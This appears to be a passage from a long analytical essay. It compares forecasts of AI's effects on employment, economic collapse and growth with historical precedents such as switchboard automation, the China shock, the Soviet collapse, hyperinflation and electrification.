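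Telephone operators are a better-documented case. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. It converted cities at different dates, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare them. They found that young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because office work and jobs such as waitressing made up for the lost operator jobs. But women who were operators when their city converted were more likely ten years later to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

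Call centers may be the next to lose jobs. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey ranked customer service clerks near the bottom of 43 occupational groups for employment growth by 2030. One economist in the survey expected that, if AI progressed rapidly, it would outperform call center workers by 2030 and people would lose jobs faster than they could retrain, but thought that job markets would have adapted by 2050. Much the same happened after AT&T automated its telephone switchboards, when younger women found work more easily than the former operators did.

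### The precedents and the forecasts on one scale

A forecaster can compare these cases with current AI forecasts by converting everything to percentage points of total employment per year. For AI this takes some arithmetic. Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of American workers, and all others. In their extreme case, cognitive employment in 2030 is 21.5% lower than it would be without AI:

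0.215 × 62.4 = 13.4 points of total employment

The scenarios diverge only after mid-2026, so nearly all of this change happens in three and a half years, at 3.8 points a year. In the substantial case, cognitive employment is 4% lower, which is 0.7 points a year.

The surveyed economists implicitly attribute to AI a 4.2-point drop in participation by 2050, equivalent to about 7% of jobs, or 0.3 points a year. The median Metaculus forecast is that employment will fall 4% between 2025 and 2035, or 0.4 points a year.

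| Case | Period | Points a year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1900–1960 | 0.5 | Share of all workers |
| Manufacturing | 2000–2019 | 0.24 | Share of all jobs |
| Factory jobs lost to Chinese imports | 2000–2007 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Jobs lost in one sector |
| Film processing | 2010–2015 | Under 0.01 | Jobs lost in one occupation |
| AI, substantial case | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.7 | Cognitive jobs lost |
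| AI, extreme case | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 3.8 | Cognitive jobs lost |
| AI, Metaculus median | 2025–2035 | 0.4 | Fall in all jobs |
| AI, economists under rapid progress | 2025–2050 | 0.3 | Fall in all jobs due to AI |

The Metaculus and economists' forecasts count net job losses across the whole economy, while the figures for farming and manufacturing count losses in one sector, which growth elsewhere more than made up for. The forecasts are therefore more unusual than they look, even though the declines they predict are slower than farming's and only a little faster than manufacturing's. Over the sixty years in the farm table, the total number of American workers more than doubled. The closest recent parallel to a net loss is the 2000s, when the number of payroll jobs ended the decade slightly below where it had started, after two recessions. A 4% fall over ten years would be several times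 as large. This reference class therefore includes many sectors that shrank but almost no examples of a lasting net loss of jobs.

The decline forecast on Metaculus also speeds up, with the median implying almost no change up to 2030 and then a loss of 0.7 points a year until 2035. Some individual forecasters expect much larger losses. Ľuboš Saloky, another of the platform's professionals, forecasts a fall of roughly 11% by 2035, or over a point a year.

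We can also compare these speeds with the rate of retirement. A career lasts about forty years, so roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year, and the occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs if employers stop hiring. The farm workforce shrank by 2.3% a year between 1940 and 1960. Factory employment fell by about 4% a year in the 2000s, faster than retirement alone would allow. When Metaculus launched its job forecasts, its forecasters expected the occupations they considered most vulnerable to AI to shrink by 17.2% by 2035, or 1.9% a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, cognitive employment falls by almost 7% a year, about half the rate of decline in film processing jobs but across most of the economy.

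Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey reasoned about speed in a similar way. One superforecaster noted that labor force participation had fallen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since its peak around 2000, mainly because the population was aging. The forecaster raised the annual decline to 0.5 points for slow AI progress, 0.7 for moderate progress and 1.0 for rapid progress. This method is transparent because a critic can accept the 0.2 and dispute the additions for AI, but those additions are not based on any historical rate.

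Another superforecaster wrote that in a bad version of the rapid scenario, AI might have "a roughly covid-sized impact" on labor force participation by 2030, a drop of about three percentage points. The pandemic is useful for picturing the size of such a loss but is a poor guide to how long it would last. Participation regained most of its losses as businesses reopened, whereas a firm that has automated a job has no reason to reopen it.

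### Whether the work can move elsewhere again

Optimists argue that new work has always replaced the old. Farm workers' children went into factories and offices, and areas that lost their furniture plants gained clinics and restaurants. One professional forecaster at Metaculus expects new jobs to appear because this "has happened in every past technological revolution". The forecaster also gives two narrower reasons why employment could hold up in 2030. A job often survives even when AI can do most of it, because one remaining step needs a person. And when a service becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment doesn't fall. But the forecaster expects AI to have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh all three effects and cause mass unemployment.

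If AI progresses rapidly, the surveyed economists expect the share of the labor force in care and service occupations to grow at close to the pace at which Americans left farming. This broad group was 46% of the labor force in 2025, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 was about 57%, a rise of some 0.4 points a year. Superforecasters and AI experts expected smaller rises, to 52% and 50%, and the public expected a fall to 42%.

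Across 42 occupational groups, the share of economists who expected growth by 2030 had almost no correlation with a standard measure of how much of the groups' work AI can do. The economists may have been extending existing trends, such as the growth of health care. They may also believe that exposure to AI can create jobs as well as destroy them.

Economists can roughly measure how fast new work appears. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared the tasks that machines took over with the new tasks that people began to do. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 the new tasks roughly kept pace, but from 1987 to 2017 they replaced only about half of what automation removed. Korinek and colleagues cite these estimates and use the ratio as an input. Their modest case keeps the recent ratio of 0.5, their substantial case halves it, and their extreme case assumes that AI creates no new tasks for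 people. If AI automates 10% of all work, the net loss in these cases is 5%, 7.5% and 10% respectively, before any other adjustment.

An optimist who relies on the postwar decades and a pessimist who relies on the period since 1987 are therefore using different halves of the same series. The later half seems the better starting point because it covers the spread of computers. No historical period supports a ratio of zero, so a forecaster who assumes one needs an argument about AI itself.

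Pessimists get most of their evidence from the China shock. It reduced employment by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, but in exposed zones more children grew up poor and more working-age adults died, mainly men from drug overdoses. The harm was large because the job losses were concentrated. Economists had underestimated it. According to Autor and colleagues, trade models of the time implied that workers would move between sectors and regions, spreading the losses thinly. But older studies of mass layoffs had found that laid-off workers tended to earn less permanently and that less educated workers seldom moved.

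How much of this applies to AI depends partly on where jobs are lost. Silicon Valley was highly exposed to Chinese imports because it made computer hardware, but it gained so many well-paid jobs outside manufacturing that the economists excluded it from their analysis as an outlier. Many cognitive jobs are in large cities with varied economies, which might recover in the same way. But a varied economy helps only if its other industries are still hiring, and AI could shrink several of them at once.

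The most serious objection to using either precedent is that displaced workers in those cases, or at least their children, could find other kinds of work. Tractors could not do factory work, and Chinese imports could not replace a nurse or a waiter. But an AI that can do most cognitive work could take over both the job a person loses and the job that person would have applied for next.

A reasonable reply for the next few years is that plenty of work is physical or depends on a person being present. At launch, Metaculus forecasters expected jobs for nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers to grow by 2035, and much the same fields absorbed workers after the China shock. Forecasters now expect a mild decline in teaching jobs, even though they still think parents want a human in the classroom. They also expect robots to start replacing warehouse workers by 2035, although studies of exposure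 to AI rate that work as fairly safe.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, too, there is work outside the cognitive occupations, and it pays a third more than it would without AI. But cognitive workers have difficulty moving into it. In the 2010s, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations (28% of sales and office workers, and 10% of managers and professionals). Korinek and colleagues argue that moving would be harder still if a large part of the workforce tried it at once, before employers had created the new jobs. Their extreme case therefore cuts the rate at which cognitive workers find jobs outside these occupations to about a quarter of normal, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

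Even this may be too optimistic about displaced workers. In the model, a former manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, but the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite find that displaced workers typically lose 10% to 20% of their pay. The model also assumes that robots will not improve rapidly before 2030. If they did, as in the survey's rapid scenario, the physical jobs would be at risk too, and the reply to the objection would be much weaker.

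### Gradual losses that arrive in a recession

Annual averages can also mislead because employers don't cut jobs evenly over time. In March 2026 Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a recession within a few years could bring job losses from AI "much bigger" than those after the 2008 financial crisis. Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* links the warning to the slow recovery after 2008, when firms automated work instead of rehiring. Gopinath gave no probability for this risk.

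US payrolls fell by about 6% in the two years after the start of 2008, or about three points a year. The Metaculus forecast is for a decline of less than 6% over ten years. But if most of that decline came in a single two-year slump, the pace would be up to two points a year, and displaced workers would be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring. People who lose their jobs in a recession lose more earnings, and for longer, than those who lose them in good times.

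Current forecasts handle recessions poorly. Korinek and colleagues' model has no business cycle and leaves out the feedback by which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs. In the Institute's survey, at least one superforecaster allowed for a recession before 2030 that permanently lowers labor force participation, but readers can't tell from the published medians how many others did. Metaculus's question about employment in a growing economy should help show how much of the expected job loss depends on a downturn.

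Gopinath also gave a reason not to be reassured by AI's small effects on employment so far. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, investment held up for two years and the warnings of economic damage looked foolish, but later estimates of the damage were very large. Korinek and colleagues likewise think the small effects so far are consistent with both their modest case and the early stages of something more extreme.

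## Precedents for sudden collapse: the end of the Soviet economy and hyperinflation

The end of the Soviet economy and the worst hyperinflations did their damage within a few years, whereas mechanization took most of a century to displace most American farm workers. Hardly any published forecasts about AI are based on either kind of collapse.

Writers on AI usually mention the Soviet Union for reasons other than its fall in output. In an essay published by the IMF (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses the Soviet case to argue that central planners can copy known technologies but struggle to invent new ones. In *The five stages of collapse of planned economy*, the blogger webaligo compares subsidized Soviet factories with the AI investment boom but adds that this is not a prediction of collapse. Slackfeed's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025) claims that very rapid AI progress is "likely"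 to bring down states or change regimes even in the best case, but gives no probability.

Other writers choose different comparisons. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented, and takes all its cases from the history of technology. In *If you thought the global financial crisis was bad*, the short-seller Carson Block expects a crash and compares it with 2008.

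The closest published use of such a precedent is in *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026), an essay written in a day. It compares East Germany after reunification with a scenario in which AI removes a large number of jobs within a decade and new ones appear much later. Reunification in 1990 exposed East German firms to direct competition from Western firms, which were about three times as productive. Many East German firms closed, and the share of working-age adults with a job fell from 83% in 1990 to 65% in 1999, about two percentage points a year.

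Unlike Russia, East Germany resembles an AI shock in that goods never ran short. West German firms could supply the East with better and cheaper products than its own factories made, so local workers lost their market. But West Germany, which had four times the East's population, also sent it about €80 billion a year. Half of that went on benefits such as pensions and unemployment pay, and the East's median disposable income settled at about 85% of the West German level. Workers displaced by AI would need someone to fund transfers on that scale.

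Even with that money, births in the East fell by 40% in a single year and took until about 2010 to return to their old level. Thirty years later, East Germans who had lost their jobs still trusted institutions less than those who hadn't. London treats this as evidence that a basic income would not prevent political trouble. That is plausible, but East Germans also lost their state, currency and laws in the same year, so job losses can't account for all of it.

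### How far output fell

Russia and the other Soviet republics had no such neighbor. By World Bank estimates, Russian output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, with one brief pause, and regained its 1990 level only around 2007. Ukraine's output fell by about 60% and has never returned to its 1990 level. Poland, which also gave up central planning, lost just under a fifth of its output and was back at its 1989 level by the mid-1990s.

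| Country | Fall in output after 1990 | Fall in male life expectancy, 1989–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40% | 6.6 years |
| Estonia | 35% | 4.6 years |
| Latvia | 51% | 4.5 years |
| Lithuania | 44% | 4.2 years |
| Ukraine | 59% | 3.7 years |
| Belarus | 35% | 3.3 years |
| Uzbekistan | 18% | 1.6 years (from 1990) |

The official figures probably exaggerate the loss. Soviet managers had reason to overstate their output, and private firms later had reason to hide theirs from tax inspectors. Russian electricity use fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 1998, which suggests a smaller but still enormous drop in real activity.

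The economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer gave one explanation for why output fell so far. Under central planning, a factory often had a single supplier for each part, and the planners made that supplier deliver. Once they stopped, any supplier could sell to somebody else. Suppose a tractor plant needs ten parts and each supplier has a 5% chance of failing to deliver. The chance that all ten arrive is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The plant can lose 40% of its output even though 95% of the parts are available. Output also fell because the government slashed its arms orders, trade between the republics collapsed, and firms couldn't get credit.

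### Unpaid wages and early deaths

Unemployment understates how bad the collapse was. In Russia it rose from about 5% in 1992 to 13% in 1998, and employment fell by roughly 15%, far less than output. Most of the adjustment came through pay rather than jobs. Prices rose about twenty-six-fold during 1992, so employers could cut real wages drastically without reducing nominal pay. Many then stopped paying on time. By the late 1990s, employers owed back pay to more than half of Russian workers.

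Russian workers stayed in their jobs partly because the factory also supplied their housing, clinic or kindergarten, and unemployment benefit was tiny. Managers kept them because dismissals meant severance pay and trouble with local officials. In East Germany, where wages rose quickly toward Western levels and the state paid decent benefits, a similar shock produced mass unemployment. American employers seldom cut nominal pay and can dismiss people easily, so the same loss of output in the United States would affect employment more as it did in East Germany. A forecaster who took Russia's unemployment figures as a precedent would underestimate American job losses.

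The worst effect of the Soviet collapse was the rise in deaths. Brainerd and Cutler's *Autopsy on an Empire* (2005) reports that life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994 for men, and by 3.3 years for women. Economic shocks usually hurt infants and the old most. In Russia, infant mortality fell, while the death rate rose by 74% among men aged 35 to 44 and by 14% among those aged 75 to 84. Heart disease, strokes and other circulatory illnesses accounted for 42% of the increase among men. Violence, suicide, accidents and alcohol poisoning accounted for another third.

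Brainerd and Cutler examined six possible explanations for the rise in mortality after the Soviet collapse. Hospitals had deteriorated, but in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk more people were having strokes, and a stroke was no more likely to be fatal in 1994 than in 1987. Alcohol and the stress of expecting a bad future mattered most, but much of the increase in mortality remains unexplained.

Across the former communist countries, male mortality tended to rise more where GDP per person fell further, but this relationship weakened over time. The correlation between the two changes was −0.60 from 1989 to 1994 and only −0.13 from 1994 to 2000. There were also exceptions, such as Ukraine, which lost far more output than Russia although its men lost fewer years of life. London infers from the fall in East German deaths that transfers can prevent a mortality crisis. However, deaths also hardly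 rose in Poland or the Czech Republic, which had no rich neighbor paying their pensions.

### What forecasters expected

Most economists had expected a short recession. Poland's government, which developed its program with the IMF, planned for output to fall by about 3% in 1990, but it fell by about 12%, according to estimates at the time. In October 1991 Boris Yeltsin told Russians that life would be worse for about six months and the economy would stabilize by the following autumn. The Hungarian economist János Kornai later coined the term "transformational recession" for this kind of slump, which hardly any textbooks had described.

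Some economists then expected the recovery too soon. Richard Layard and John Parker published *The Coming Russian Boom* in 1996, two years before Russia defaulted on its debt. The boom eventually came, with output growing by about 7% a year from 1999 to 2008, but an investor who acted on the book in 1996 would have lost a lot of money first.

The sociologist Randall Collins had more success predicting the political collapse. *AI and Social Theory* (2024) recounts his prediction, published in 1980, that the Soviet Union would break up. In his model, an empire that grows too large stretches its resources, loses legitimacy at home and eventually breaks down. The model did not estimate economic output. The economists of the early 1990s could see the state breaking up and still badly misjudged the size of the recession.

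### When the Soviet case would apply to AI

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why market economies survive crises, puts the Soviet Union from 1929 to 1991 in a separate category, the "non-price regime", because planners set prices that carried no information about scarcity. A forecaster could use this as a reason to leave the Soviet collapse out of any reference class for the United States. But most of the fall in Russian output came after the government freed most prices in January 1992. The recession therefore occurred mostly in a badly functioning market economy, which seems more relevant to the United States than the planned economy before it.

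The stronger reason to doubt the Soviet precedent is that Russian firms lost the ability to make things, while automation lets firms make more with fewer people. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, AI raises GDP. The precedent would apply only if AI first damaged whatever lets firms trade with one another, such as courts, payment systems or the government itself. Mass unemployment might cause that damage through politics. A forecaster who thinks so needs to estimate the probability that the state breaks down, using past political crises, which have little to do with technology.

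One theoretical model has output rising and the economy collapsing at the same time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents drain resources for purposes that nobody wants, and the stock of capital changes each year by:

output − human consumption − resources drained by AI − wear and tear

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, people consume 70, and 20 of capital wears out, so capital grows by 10. If AI agents drain 15, capital shrinks by 5 a year, even if measured GDP keeps rising because the agents make huge numbers of transactions. GDP forecasters would miss this collapse for years, but it depends on the drain growing faster than productivity, and we can't estimate that rate from any past economy.

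### Hyperinflation

The usual definition of hyperinflation comes from the economist Phillip Cagan in 1956. An episode begins in the month when prices rise by more than 50%, and ends when the monthly rate falls below 50% and stays there for at least a year. At 50% a month, prices rise about 130-fold in a year. In Hungary in July 1946, prices doubled every fifteen hours.

*World Hyperinflations* (Hanke and Krus, 2012) presented the first systematic table of hyperinflations, with 56 episodes. The table has since grown to 71, and *On Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Saade, 2025) added the last four. Good price data are often missing, so the compilers sometimes rely on wholesale prices or exchange rates (Conversable Economist, *A Systematic List of Hyperinflations*, 2012). For Greece, they estimated inflation from the price of gold coins (Hanke and Krus, *Hanke-Krus Hyperinflation Table*).

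The choice of measure affects which episodes are included. One of the four additions is the group of African countries that used the CFA franc in 1994. Hanke and Saade used parallel-market exchange rates to put its peak at about 101% a month. That January, the governments had halved the currency's official value against the French franc, which immediately doubled the exchange rate. Consumer prices in most member countries rose by roughly 30% over the whole year, far less than in Hungary. A review on Mises Wire also calls the thirty-day minimum duration rather short.

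More than a quarter of the original 56 episodes took place in the former Soviet republics in the 1990s, and several of those were single price jumps in January 1992, when governments lifted price controls. A forecaster who counts the Soviet collapse and these hyperinflations as separate precedents is largely counting the same event twice. The table also includes only hyperinflations, so it can't show how many governments ran similar risks and escaped. Any reference class chosen by its outcome has this problem.

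The typical hyperinflation starts with a loss of output. French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's industrial Ruhr in 1923, Zimbabwe's government seized commercial farms from 2000, and Venezuela's oil revenue collapsed in the 2010s. Tax revenue falls, nobody will lend to the government, and the central bank creates money to cover the gap. Inflation then reduces the value of the remaining revenue. If prices rise by 50% a month and taxes arrive two months late, the government receives 1 ÷ 1.5², or 44%, of what it was owed in real terms. People also spend money as fast as they can, so the government has to print more to buy the same amount. Peter Bernholz, an economist who studied about thirty hyperinflations, found that they resulted from deficits of 40% or more of government spending, covered with new money.

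AI could plausibly cause one link in this chain, a fall in tax revenue. Most tax revenue comes directly or indirectly from work, and the accountancy publication AB magazine warned that mass unemployment would cut revenue just as governments wanted to pay everyone a basic income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that if AI replaces labor, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, whose share of American GDP has stayed fairly steady at about 60% for over a century.

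But the other links are much weaker. When Zimbabwe lost its harvests, little was left to tax, whereas under automation the output still exists and has an owner. Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for gloomy forecasts, told Fortune (2026) that governments would respond either with a basic income or by taking shares in technology companies. He assumed 10% growth and called his forecast optimistic.

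A large deficit is not enough to cause hyperinflation, even when the central bank buys much of the debt. In 2020 the US government borrowed 48 cents of every dollar it spent and the Federal Reserve bought much of the new debt, but inflation later peaked at about 9% a year. The Bank of Japan bought about half of its government's bonds while prices barely moved for most of two decades.

People who write about AI and prices disagree about whether AI will lead to inflation. Brown (2026), in *The Abundance Paradigm*, quotes a post by Elon Musk proposing a "universal high income" paid by federal check. Musk expects no inflation, because AI and robots would increase output far faster than the money supply grows. *When AI-Driven Deflation Collides With America’s Debt-Saturated Economy*, from the investment newsletter International Man, predicts that AI will push prices down. It argues that falling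 prices would make debts unpayable, so the Federal Reserve will create enormous inflation to prevent this.

Musk's post gave no amount, but if each of 270 million American adults received $50,000 a year, the checks would total $13.5 trillion. If the government paid for them entirely with new money, the money supply of about $23 trillion would grow by nearly 60% in the first year. For prices to stay level, output would have to grow by the same percentage, about four times the growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case. Musk's claim therefore fails unless taxes pay for most of the checks. But if prices rose in proportion to the money supply, inflation would be about 4% a month, far below Cagan's threshold. Hyperinflation would require the government to keep printing money as people abandoned the currency, and by then the cause would be political.

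### A collapse story built from a mechanism

The best-known AI collapse story of 2026 uses neither the Soviet collapse nor hyperinflation as a precedent. Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) in February as an investment memo dated June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak and federal receipts are 12% below the official projection. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's real fall in share prices.

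In this scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and use the savings to buy more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies sell less and cut staff too, and the cycle repeats. Software companies then default on loans held by life insurers, and well-paid borrowers fall behind on their mortgages. Prices fall along the way, unlike in hyperinflation. The scenario's 12% drop in federal receipts would raise the 2025 US deficit from about a quarter of spending to about a third, before any extra payments to the unemployed.

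Citrini Research illustrates the loop with a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers have lost, half now goes to AI suppliers and half to shareholders or, through lower prices, to customers. Total demand falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers would have. If the workers would have spent 90% and the recipients spend half, demand drops by $12 million. If AI suppliers put their share straight into data centers, as they do elsewhere in the story, demand drops by less.

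In the essay's story, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. White-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending, so if 2% of them stopped buying anything beyond necessities, the total would fall by only about 1.5%. The larger figure requires the layoffs to fall mostly on the highest earners or people who still have jobs to start saving out of fear, and the essay assumes both.

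Critics mostly attacked the mechanism. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* argues that inertia will probably slow adoption outside a few sectors such as software. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from the same events and reaches the opposite result. In Citrini Research's version, AI shopping agents avoid card fees and hurt the payment companies, whereas in Bloch's, cheaper transactions lead people to buy more and the card companies' revenue recovers. Exley, in *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 2*, predicts that tens of millions of highly paid workers will become permanently unemployable.

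These writers reason entirely from the inside view, so a reader can find a flaw in any one step without learning how likely the whole scenario is. A forecaster can at least compare the endpoints with history. US unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982 and 10% in 2009, so the 10.2% in Citrini Research's essay has precedents even if its cause doesn't. But the essay also has labor's share of GDP falling from 56% to 46% in four years, about sixteen times faster than the share's earlier fall of eight points over fifty years.

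### A record that includes the ordinary years

The cases so far can't be used to estimate how often economies collapse, because they leave out the years without a collapse. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) includes those years. It uses annual figures for GDP per person in 36 countries and consumer spending per person in 24, and defines a crisis as a fall of at least 10% from peak to trough.

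Barro and Ursúa found 152 GDP crises, with an average fall of 21% over three and a half years, and 95 consumption crises. Of the 4,653 country-years of GDP data, 530 are crisis years and 4,123 are normal. Dividing 152 by 4,123 gives a chance of about 3.7% a year that a crisis begins. Counting only falls of 15% or more roughly halves that chance. The estimate also depends on measurement. When Barro and Ursúa smoothed the data to remove brief dips and errors, the number of GDP crises dropped from 152 to 70.

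A slightly larger set of 39 countries, some with incomplete data, shows when the crises happened:

| Period | Falls in GDP of 10% or more | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Spanish Civil War and late 1930s | 5 | 17% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| Since then, OECD countries (mostly rich) | 6 | 13% |
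| Since then, other countries | 24 | 17% |

Barro and Ursúa argue that even someone interested only in the United States should use the worldwide record, because the country has had too few disasters to show whether it has been skillful or lucky. Their critics can point to the six postwar cases in rich countries, two of which were the winding down of war production in the United States and Britain. The 2008 financial crisis would not count as a disaster in the US, where output per person fell by about 5%. Citrini Research's scenario may not count either, since it gives no total for the fall in output.

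Consumption may be the better measure for AI, since people fear that output will rise while households get little of it. Britain went through something like this in both world wars. Consumer spending per person fell by 17% each time while GDP per person rose slightly, because the government took a larger share of output for the military. These cases match that fear more closely than anything in the Soviet record, although their cause was war.

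The loss in the average disaster is also partly temporary. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated that consumption falls by about 30% over about six years, then recovers roughly half of the loss.

The 2008 dataset omits the two collapses in this section that were not wartime disasters. Barro and Ursúa had not made enough progress on the Russian data to include Russia, and they joined West German growth before 1991 to united Germany's growth afterward, so the East German slump does not appear. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa 2011), an update, extended the GDP data to 40 countries. In the 2008 data, the clearest trace of the Soviet collapse among the rich countries is in Finland, which lost 12% of its output per person in the early 1990s, a crisis often blamed on the loss of its trade with the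 Soviet Union.

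## Precedents for faster growth: electrification, computers and the Industrial Revolution

Economists who expect AI to speed up growth a little tend to compare it with electricity and computers, while people who expect growth to rise tenfold tend to compare it with the Industrial Revolution or the start of farming.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists noted that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions of faster growth. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more.

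### Forty years from power station to productivity boom

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Before that, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, which turned all day no matter how few machines were in use.

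The first electric factories replaced only the steam engine and kept the long shafts that drove the machines. One motor in a textile mill might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually each machine got its own motor. Only this last change let owners place machines in whatever order suited the work. Devine found that electricity saved a little energy, but that most of the benefit came from reorganizing the factory.

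| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 87 |
| 1899 | 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

Output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, while electric motors rose from 5% to 53% of capacity. In the 1920s it grew by 5.6% a year. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which noted that the boom came four decades after Edison's first power stations opened. He credited electric motors with about half of the acceleration in factory productivity. Devine also mentions the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. Ford, for example, cut the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. A forecaster who credits the whole boom to electricity would therefore overestimate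 what a general-purpose technology can do by itself.

David was responding to a remark the economist Robert Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Measured productivity growth slowed further before it recovered. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour in American business grew by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, against about 3.1% between 1950 and 1972. Later revisions, which began to count software as investment, raised the 1988–1996 figure. Growth then picked up to roughly 3% a year until about 2004, when it fell back. David had correctly predicted a recovery since 1989, though it lasted less than a decade.

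The lag depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The last column below applies each lag to AI, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Technology | Starting point | Productivity pickup | Lag | Same lag for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First power stations, 1882 | About 1920 | 38 years | 2060 |
| Electricity | Motors reach 5% of factory capacity, 1899 | About 1920 | 21 years | 2043 |
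| Computers | First commercial machines, 1951 | About 1996 | 45 years | 2067 |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | About 1996 | 25 years | 2047 |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | About 1996 | 15 years | 2037 |

Two forecasters can agree on the reference class and still date the boom thirty years apart. The date matters for the survey's 2050 question, which asked about average growth between 2045 and 2050. A boom that began in 2037 and lasted as long as the one from computers would be over by then, and one that began in 2060 would start too late to affect the answer. One surveyed economist wrote that if the fast phase came between 2040 and 2045, growth in the next five years would probably be much lower.

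### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes and train its staff. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this work takes a lot of labor and money, but that national accounts mostly don't record the result as an asset.

Take an invented economy whose workers and machines can make 100 units of goods a year:

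1. Before the technology arrives, the economy makes 100 units, and measured productivity is 100.
2. Workers then spend 4% of their time reorganizing. They make 96 units of goods, plus know-how worth 4 units that nobody counts. Measured productivity falls by 4%, although the economy produces as much as before.
3. The reorganization ends, and the know-how lets the same workers make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by almost 15%. Of the 14 extra units, 4 come from workers returning to their ordinary jobs and 10 are the return on know-how that the economy had already paid for.

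Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, and its growth is too high later. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape. The error disappears once firms invest in the hidden assets at a steady rate.

To estimate the size of the error, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the stock market. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be hidden know-how. On this basis, the researchers put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, with the gap still widening by about 0.3 points a year. By their estimates, official growth figures were still too low thirty years after Solow's remark, even though the computer boom had ended. A stock market bubble would inflate these estimates, because it would look like a large stock of know-how.

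The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude much from weak productivity figures in AI's early years, but it isn't evidence that a boom will follow. At that stage, firms building something valuable and firms wasting their money look the same in the statistics. David lists overselling among the explanations economists gave for the computer paradox.

### What the surveyed economists did with these precedents

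One economist in the survey, who forecast 3% growth up to 2030, wrote that general-purpose technologies had taken two to four decades to raise productivity. This economist expected AI to do so faster, because firms can rent it through the cloud without building much themselves, and thought its effect on growth would be mostly over by 2050.

Another economist used the J-curve directly in a forecast of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain. Total factor productivity has historically grown at about 0.45 times the rate of output per hour. The economist lowered this ratio to 0.4 for the years up to 2030 and raised it to 0.5 for 2050. If output per hour grew by 2% a year, the forecast for total factor productivity growth would be 0.8% up to 2030 and 1.0% for 2050, instead of 0.9%.

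A superforecaster chose the American postwar boom instead, putting growth from 1949 to 1969 at 5.3% a year (it was closer to 4.4%). For 2050, the forecaster used 5.3% if AI progress was slow, 1.5 times that if it was moderate, and roughly double, or over 10%, if it was rapid. The forecaster predicted 2.5% for 2030, the same as the median.

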